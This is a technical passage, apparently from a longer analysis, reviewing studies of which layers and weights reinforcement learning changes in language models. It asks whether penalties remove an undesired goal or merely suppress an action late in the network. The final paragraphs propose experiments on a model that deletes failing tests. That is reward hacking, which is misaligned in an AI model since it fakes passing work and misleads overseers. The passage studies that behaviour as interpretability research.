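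Plain gradient descent on B changes the layer's effective weights by −αp · δxᵀAᵀA, whereas full training would change them by −αp · δxᵀ. The random matrix A therefore determines which parts of the input the first correction can respond to. In the coding agent's small network, full training of the lower layer on inputs 1 and 3 had no effect on the situation with inputs 6 and −2. If A is the single row (0.6, 0.8), it maps the first pair of inputs to 3 and the second to 2, so the correction to the totals carries over to the second situation at two thirds of its strength. A restriction meant to save memory can therefore make a penalty affect situations that full training would have left unchanged.

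A random A of the usual size multiplies each adapted layer's first-step share by roughly r divided by the layer's number of inputs. If that ratio is the same for all adapted layers, the division among them hardly changes on average. Layers without adapters get no share, so adapting only the transformer blocks sets the output matrix's share to zero.

The zero start isn't necessary. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports better accuracy when both matrices start nonzero, particularly at small learning rates. With that initialization, A receives a gradient from the first step.

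### How many weights change

So far the arithmetic has concerned single steps and small networks. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning. Across 7 algorithms and 10 models, only about 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. (Several of the algorithms, such as DPO, learn from fixed pairs of answers and aren't policy-gradient methods, but PPO and GRPO gave similar results.)

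The changed weights were spread across early and late layers. Nearly all weight matrices had a similar fraction of changed weights, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models did at least as well on average, scoring 72.2% against 69.8% on a set of mathematics problems, so the weights that visibly changed seem to be enough to produce the improvement. However, neither the fraction of a layer's weights that changed nor the distance they moved measures that layer's share of the update.

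In one run, about 8% of the parameters changed during training but returned to their starting values. Cancellation could explain this, but so could random variation between batches. Mukherjee and colleagues believe most of the remaining weights never changed because the training data came from close to the model's own distribution. Removing the KL term lowered the share of unchanged weights only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

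### Changes that rounding hides

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that most weights got no gradient. The released models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. The gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number, so a small change to a large weight is lost in rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. Zhu and colleagues used a test equivalent to checking whether the stored numbers were identical, and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

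Miahi and Belilovsky measured single steps in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on mathematics. About 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients, but about 99% were unchanged after the step when rounded to bfloat16. This happens because Adam's step size is fixed. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 moves by about 0.000003 per step, but its rounded value changes only after it has moved by about 0.00004.

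The training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, so small steps add up, and about 13 steps in the same direction would be enough to change the rounded weight. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain the sparsity over a whole run. As a rough estimate from the sign ratio, a weight of 0.01 ends a 400-step run unchanged only if its positive and negative gradients were split more evenly than about 52 to 48, so a weight that looks untouched may have received hundreds of updates that mostly cancelled.

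Zhu and colleagues propose that the pretrained model determines which weights visibly change. They compared five runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. In the attention and feed-forward matrices of the 13th layer, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) builds on this explanation but doesn't test it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different reinforcement-learning runs don't converge on shared directions of change. This is compatible with the overlap, since two runs can change the same weights in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* also finds that supervised fine-tuning changes the output matrix significantly and reinforcement learning doesn't, which is further evidence against a correction confined to the last layer.

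Adam moves large and small weights by similar amounts, so rounding hides changes to large weights first. A map of changed weights therefore partly shows where the small weights are. Zhu and colleagues found that training only small weights outside each matrix's dominant directions closely followed full training, while training only the weights in those directions did worst.

### Which components move, and when

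In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of its own size. This avoids the rounding problem but still counts small weights as changed more readily than large ones. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H models. Within attention, the value and output matrices had the largest share of changed weights, at 5.6% to 8.5%. This fits the earlier calculation that a penalty reaches a confident head's values more easily than its attention scores, though smaller weights in those matrices could also explain it.

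Runwal and colleagues write that attention layers change most, followed by feed-forward layers. But in their figures for Granite after one of the training mixtures, the relative change is 0.0006 in the feed-forward layers and 0.0003 in attention, so we can't safely conclude that penalties mainly change attention.

They also tracked the weights over 960 training steps. About 1.5% of the weights had moved by more than 1% at step 20, and 5% to 6% had by the end. Most of the movement happened in the first 200 to 400 steps. In Nemotron-H, the attention weights had moved 80% of their final distance by step 400. Steady movement in one direction would have covered 42% by then, and a random walk about 65%, so the early changes were either larger or more consistent than the later ones.

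The pattern was nearly the same whether runs started from the base model or from a version with extra pretraining on mathematics, code and science. The total weight change at the end differed by less than 20%, but the models with extra pretraining became far better at the hardest problems. Similar amounts of change in the same components can thus have very different effects.

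## Where reinforcement learning changes trained models

To find which layers reinforcement learning relies on, researchers have measured how far each layer's weights move, the gradients that reach it, the changes in its activations, and the effects of freezing it or swapping it between models. These four measures can disagree even in a tiny network, so weight movement alone doesn't settle which layers matter.

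If the chain has a goal weight of 2, a plan weight of 0.5 and a last weight of 1, one Adam step with a learning rate of 0.1 after a penalty lowers every weight by 0.1, and the logit falls from 1 to 0.684.

| Measure | Goal weight | Plan weight | Last weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the action's log-probability | 0.134 | 0.538 | 0.269 |
| Distance the weight moves | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in the activation that the weight computes | −0.1 | −0.24 | −0.316 |
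| Fall in the logit if this weight stays frozen | 0.28 | 0.145 | 0.24 |

Although all three weights move equally far, the plan weight has the largest gradient, and freezing it prevents more than half of the drop in the logit. Activations closer to the output change more because each one also reflects the changes in earlier layers. Someone who looked only at the activations would think the penalty had mostly changed the last layer.

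### Large gradients in the early layers

A LoRA adapter consists of a random matrix A and a matrix B that starts at zero. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, asked whether it matters which entries of B train. They froze A and chose entries using two scores, both computed before training from the gradients on 50 training examples. One score was the absolute value of an entry's average gradient, which favors entries whose gradient keeps the same sign across examples. The other was the average squared gradient, which favors large gradients whatever their sign.

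Between 70% and 98% of the 10,000 highest-scoring entries in Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were in the first five layers. The smaller model has 36 layers and the larger has 28. The rule of thumb based on the length of the residual stream predicts this concentration in early layers for trained Pre-LN models, but the direct measurements of it came from the start of pretraining.

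Not every model had this pattern. In the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the entries with the largest mean squared gradient were spread over the first 24 layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model further trained to follow instructions, only 18% of the selected entries were in early layers. If "early" again means the first five of 28 layers, an even spread would also give 18%. Reinforcement learning often starts from a model already trained to follow instructions, so the concentration in early layers may be absent in the models where it matters.

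The selected entries, the top 0.05%, also accounted for only about 8% to 15% of the gradient's squared norm, though that is 160 to 300 times what a random set of that size would hold. So these counts show where the largest individual entries are, but the whole gradient could be spread more evenly across layers.

Sehanobish and Lovering computed the scores with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of each token in a training text, rather than with reinforcement learning. A penalty on a sampled answer uses the same derivatives of log-probabilities, but for tokens that the model generated. The two profiles are probably related, but they may not be equal.

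Within a layer, the results agree with the earlier calculation that a penalty reaches the values of a confident attention head more easily than it reaches the head's attention scores. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average absolute gradient was 0.042 for the value matrices, 0.007 for the keys and 0.006 for the queries. In the Qwen models, the value matrices contained about 1% of the entries in B but 21% to 39% of those that the first score selected.

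Sehanobish and Lovering also calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive training steps. The table gives the results on MATH, together with the fraction of the gradient that remained when they added up the steps.

| Model | Similarity, supervised training | Similarity, GRPO | Surviving fraction, supervised training | Surviving fraction, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.04 | 90% | 28% |
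| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | −0.03 | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 93% | 18% |

Most of the GRPO gradient cancelled from step to step. The contrast was weaker for the largest model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the similarity under GRPO was 0.41 and 78% of the gradient remained after cancellation. These runs sampled four answers per prompt and used small batches, so some of the variation is probably noise that larger batches would average out. With so much cancellation, repeated penalties can weaken a goal only if the penalized answers depend on its weights in a consistent way.

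### How far each layer moves

In the same study, a large gradient led to little extra movement. The highest-scoring entries had scores 100 to 1,000 times the median. Yet when Sehanobish and Lovering trained whole adapters with GRPO, the squared movement of these entries was only 1.35 to 2.05 times that of an equal number of random entries, so they moved about 16% to 43% further. Under supervised training, they moved less than the random entries. Adam rescales each weight's step, which explains most of the gap between gradient and movement.

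How far a layer moves is therefore a poor guide to the size of its gradients, and studies disagree about which layers move most. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared three released families of models that answer questions about images. The developers of all three started from the same 28-layer model and used supervised training on example answers, then reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found that the middle layers moved furthest in both stages. In the middle and late layers, the changes after reinforcement learning also lay along fewer directions than those after supervised training.

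The paper defines an update as the difference between the trained weights and the original model's weights. If this definition was also applied to the final models, the weight changes attributed to reinforcement learning include those from the earlier supervised stage.

Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, ran GRPO on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using mathematics, science questions and programming tasks. They measured how far the weights and activations had moved, and based on those measurements they trained only the first two and last two layers in some later runs of two of the models. These runs left out the middle layers, where Li and colleagues saw the most movement.

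Mukherjee and colleagues, by contrast, found a similar fraction of changed weights at every depth. Tomihari's finding about the output matrix concerns when it moved, not how far. These studies used different models and sometimes trained adapters instead of full weights, so each may be right about its own runs. None of them supports a general rule that reinforcement learning moves the late layers furthest.

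### What changes in the activations

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, followed activations while language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters learned tic-tac-toe through GRPO. The game has only 5,478 positions, so they could label every one by whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether a player had to block. They rewarded a correct answer format, legal moves and, in some runs, the best move. The trained models found the best move in 27% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models forced to use the same answer format.

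They then passed the activations through sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into separate features, and arranged the results on a map with a method called t-SNE. For each label, they calculated an F-statistic along the map's main axis, which is larger when positions with different labels lie further apart compared with the spread within each label. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the map changed most around layer 12 of 28:

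| Label | F-statistic at layer 12 before training | F-statistic at layer 12 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| How far the game has progressed | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |

The early and late layers changed comparatively little. Activations at layer 12 depend only on the weights up to that layer, so a real change there means that training changed weights in the first half of the network. This is hard to reconcile with a correction confined to the layers that select the action. The size of the change is less certain, because t-SNE can arrange similar data differently between runs.

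Nagar and Tan found much less change when they trained simple classifiers on the raw activations of a middle layer. The classifiers could identify the turn and the stage of the game perfectly both before and after training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their score for the strategic situation went from 0.861 to 0.856. GRPO had made some information more prominent, but it had not added or removed any of the information they tested for. They tested only labels they chose, and only at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed a plan that the model forms while writing its reasoning.

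Other studies found the largest changes in later layers. Sehanobish and Lovering applied the output matrix to the residual stream at each layer (the logit lens) to see which tokens the model would favor if it stopped there. They compared the 25 likeliest tokens in the trained and original models on 100 MATH problems and found that the predictions differed most in the late layers, even though most of the entries they had trained were in early ones. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased attention from a model's reasoning tokens to the image in middle and late layers, but not in early ones.

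### Why early corrections can appear late

Large gradients in early blocks and large changes in the behavior of late blocks can both occur because later blocks amplify changes made by earlier ones. Suppose a network has 28 blocks, and each block responds to any change in the stream by adding another 10% of that change in the same direction. If training alters the first block so that it writes 0.01 more into the stream, the difference grows to 0.011 after the second block and 0.131 after the last, about 13 times its original size, even though training hasn't changed any of the later blocks.

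The backward pass multiplies by the same factors. The first block's output affects the final stream 13 times as strongly as the last block's does, so its gradient is 13 times as large. If the blocks are otherwise alike, the first five receive 62% of a plain gradient-descent update and the last five receive 0.8%, though normalization would change these figures. Sehanobish and Lovering similarly suggest that the effects of early changes compound through depth. In this example, a correction that went almost entirely to the early layers should change predictions late in the network.

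The logit lens probably exaggerates the contrast. Pretraining fits the output matrix to the residual stream after the last block, so the lens can miss a change in an early layer that affects the output only through later blocks.

A decision that appears in late layers may also depend on computation in earlier ones. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's, at the position where the model gives its answer. After copying at layer 25, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without copying and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 did not change the model's behavior.

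They conclude that the late layers hold the decision, but the test covers only one token position. At layer 13, the relevant information might still be at the tokens that describe the board, and attention could move it to the answer position later. The rhyming experiments in Gemma showed this kind of transfer, since the newline began to control the rhyme only around layer 30. In that case, the gradient from a penalty on the move would flow back through attention to the board's tokens and correct the earlier layers' computations there.

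In another of their tests, they pushed the middle-layer activations along the direction that encodes whose turn it is. The move stayed the same, while random pushes of equal size disrupted it. The move therefore hardly depended on the turn in those layers, even though training had greatly changed how prominent the turn was there. By the chain rule, a penalty on the move would then send little correction through that direction. The change in the turn's prominence may be a side effect of changes that training made for other reasons.

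### Freezing layers during training

Freezing some layers during training tests whether the training needs to change them. Li and colleagues divided the 28 layers of one model family into an early third (layers 0 to 9), a middle third (10 to 18) and a late third (19 to 27), and repeated the reinforcement learning with one third frozen at a time. In the table, the alignment score is the percentage of visual mathematics problems that a model solves both from the image and from a written description of it. The reasoning score comes from mathematics problems without images, and MathVista is a public set of visual problems.

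| Training | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21 | 26 | 46.5 |
| All layers train | 29 | 34 | 48.1 |
| Early third frozen | 31 | 36 | 48.2 |
| Middle third frozen | 29 | 38 | 46.5 |
| Late third frozen | 27 | 34 | 47.9 |

Li and colleagues' results support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that the gains depend on changes to the middle and late layers and that freezing the late layers eliminates them. Freezing the late third removed two of the eight points gained in alignment and none of the eight gained in reasoning. Freezing the middle third removed the gain on MathVista and lowered a separate vision score from 33 to 25, but it produced the best reasoning score. Only the early third could be frozen without lowering any score in the table, which fits their view that early layers matter least.

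The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. The alignment and reasoning scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that each is based on about 100 test problems. With that many problems, a score of 34% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, larger than most of the differences between the frozen models.

Freezing a layer can also hide how much it normally changes, because the other layers can compensate. Suppose three weights of 1 multiply to give a logit of 1, and training continues until the logit is 0.5. If all three weights can change, each takes an equal share of the update and falls to 0.794. If one is frozen, the other two fall to 0.707 and the logit still reaches 0.5. The frozen weight would seem unimportant, even though it changes as much as the others when all three are trained. The near-equal reasoning scores are consistent with each third being able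 to compensate for the others.

If changes to the late layers alone can lower the penalized action's probability, then successful training doesn't show that a bad goal has changed. A developer who wants to remove the goal could freeze the late layers, so that the correction has to happen in earlier ones. This might weaken the goal, or it might make an early computation suppress the action directly, as in the example of the planning unit.

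### Swapping layers between models

Li and colleagues also built hybrids of the models before and after reinforcement learning by copying whole thirds of one into the other, without further training. The table gives the hybrids' reasoning scores.

| Model family | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Only the early third from the later model | The middle and late thirds from the later model |
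|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 78 | 78 | 73 | 81 |
| MMR1 | 60 | 62 | 79 | 61 |
| Revisual | 81 | 88 | 85 | 85 |

The hybrid with the middle and late thirds was the only one that improved both reasoning and alignment in all three families, which is the study's best evidence that those layers matter. But it raised reasoning scores by only one to four points, while in MMR1 the early third alone raised the score by 19. That early-third hybrid also beat the fully trained model by 17 points, so the swap did more than transfer what the model had learned from reinforcement learning. The parts of a hybrid never trained together, and their mismatch can help or hurt.

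The freezing and swapping results also come from different test conditions. Before reinforcement learning, the OpenMMReasoner model scores 78 on reasoning in the swapping test and 26 in the freezing test, so point gains shouldn't be compared across the two.

### Training only the weights with large gradients

An experiment by Sehanobish and Lovering comes closer to testing whether corrections in early layers are enough. They used GRPO to train only the highest-scoring entries of B, and compared the result with training an equal number of random entries and with training the whole adapter. Accuracies in the table are percentages of problems solved. The sparse runs on Qwen2.5-3B trained 10,000 entries, and the other sparse runs trained 50,000.

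| Model and task | Before training | Random entries | Largest mean gradient | Largest mean squared gradient | Whole adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 62.1 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 70.4 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

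In the base Qwen models, training random adapter entries produced almost no learning, while training only the selected entries matched the accuracy of training the whole adapter. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, at least 70% of the 10,000 selected entries were in the first five of 36 layers. Reinforcement learning could therefore reach full accuracy with most of its trainable weights in the early layers, which is strong evidence that learning from rewards isn't limited to the late layers.

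The selected entries differed from the random ones in depth, matrix type and gradient size, so this doesn't prove that their early position made the difference. Up to 30% of the selected entries lay outside the first five layers, and the researchers saw a smaller second peak near the output. A test of depth alone would compare entries with equally large gradients in early and late layers.

The last row also limits the finding. In the Llama model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, random entries recovered 6.6 of the 7.2 points that the whole adapter gained on MATH, but on GSM8K they left it worse than it started. Placement seems to matter most when a base model still has a lot to learn, so it may matter less for a coding agent that has already gone through several rounds of training.

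They then checked whether the scores identify the entries that a fully trained adapter uses. After ordinary GRPO training of the whole adapter, they set a fraction of the entries in B to zero, choosing either those with the highest mean squared gradient or a random set, and measured accuracy again. In Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the adapter had added 21.6 points of accuracy. At the fraction where the two methods differed most, removing high-scoring entries left accuracy 12.2 points lower than removing random ones. In each of the other three combinations of model and task, the largest gap was between 44% and 54% of the adapter's gain.

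So the size of the gradients before training is a useful predictor of which weights the result will depend on. But this knockout test does not settle how early and late layers compare, because it ranked single entries instead of layers and removed up to 75% of the entries, which must have included many in middle and late layers.

Ghosh and colleagues got mixed results when they restricted training to adapters in the first two and last two layers. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model solved 8.79% of problems on one attempt before training, 6.28% after GRPO with adapters in all layers, and 10.13% after restricted training. On Codeforces, a harder set of programming problems, training in all layers raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 0.76% to 1.70%, but restricted training left it at 0.76%.

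Restricting training to certain layers also reduces how much the model can change in total. GRPO had damaged Nemotron's programming ability, and restricting training to any four layers might have limited the damage. Testing whether the location mattered would require a comparison with adapters in four other layers. A later run increased the reward for correct code and trained only the value and output matrices of attention, and the APPS score rose to 11.83%. Sehanobish and Lovering's scores favored the same two kinds of matrix in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the two studies agree more about which components matter than about which layers do.

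### Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones

All four studies rewarded correct answers. GRPO gives below-average answers a negative advantage, so it also penalized wrong answers in these runs. Because the same step did both, the studies measured the combined effect and did not isolate the effect of the penalty.

The combined update can be distributed across the weights very differently from the penalty alone. For rewards with two possible values, the GRPO update is proportional to the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. Suppose the log-probability of a wrong answer has a sensitivity of 1.2 to an early weight and 0.5 to a late one, while the sensitivities for a right answer are 0.8 and −0.5. Both answers depend on the early weight in nearly the same way, perhaps because the model begins by reading the problem in both cases.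 Increasing the late weight makes the wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

| Update | Early weight's gradient | Late weight's gradient | Early weight's share of the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the wrong answer alone | 1.2 | 0.5 | 85% |
| Wrong answer compared with the right one | 0.4 | 1.0 | 14% |

Penalizing a bad action without rewarding an alternative may therefore change early computations more than one would expect from GRPO runs on mathematics. Those changes would also affect good answers, which use the same weights.

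Sehanobish and Lovering's scores may be closer to a single penalty than their GRPO runs are. They computed each gradient from one text, so there was no second answer to cancel the part of the gradient that two answers share, and their second score squared the gradients before averaging. The result was heavily concentrated in early layers in most base models. However, the texts were worked solutions, whereas a penalty would act on a mistake the model itself had made.

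Tang and colleagues trained language models on penalties alone, but the results described earlier concern entropy and text quality. In a more direct experiment, researchers could take a model that sometimes deletes failing tests, penalize only the deletions, and record each layer's gradient before Adam rescales it. They could then edit the activations that represent the model's aim, before and after training, to see whether the aim still drives its behavior. The maze and Sokoban experiments already include this editing step.
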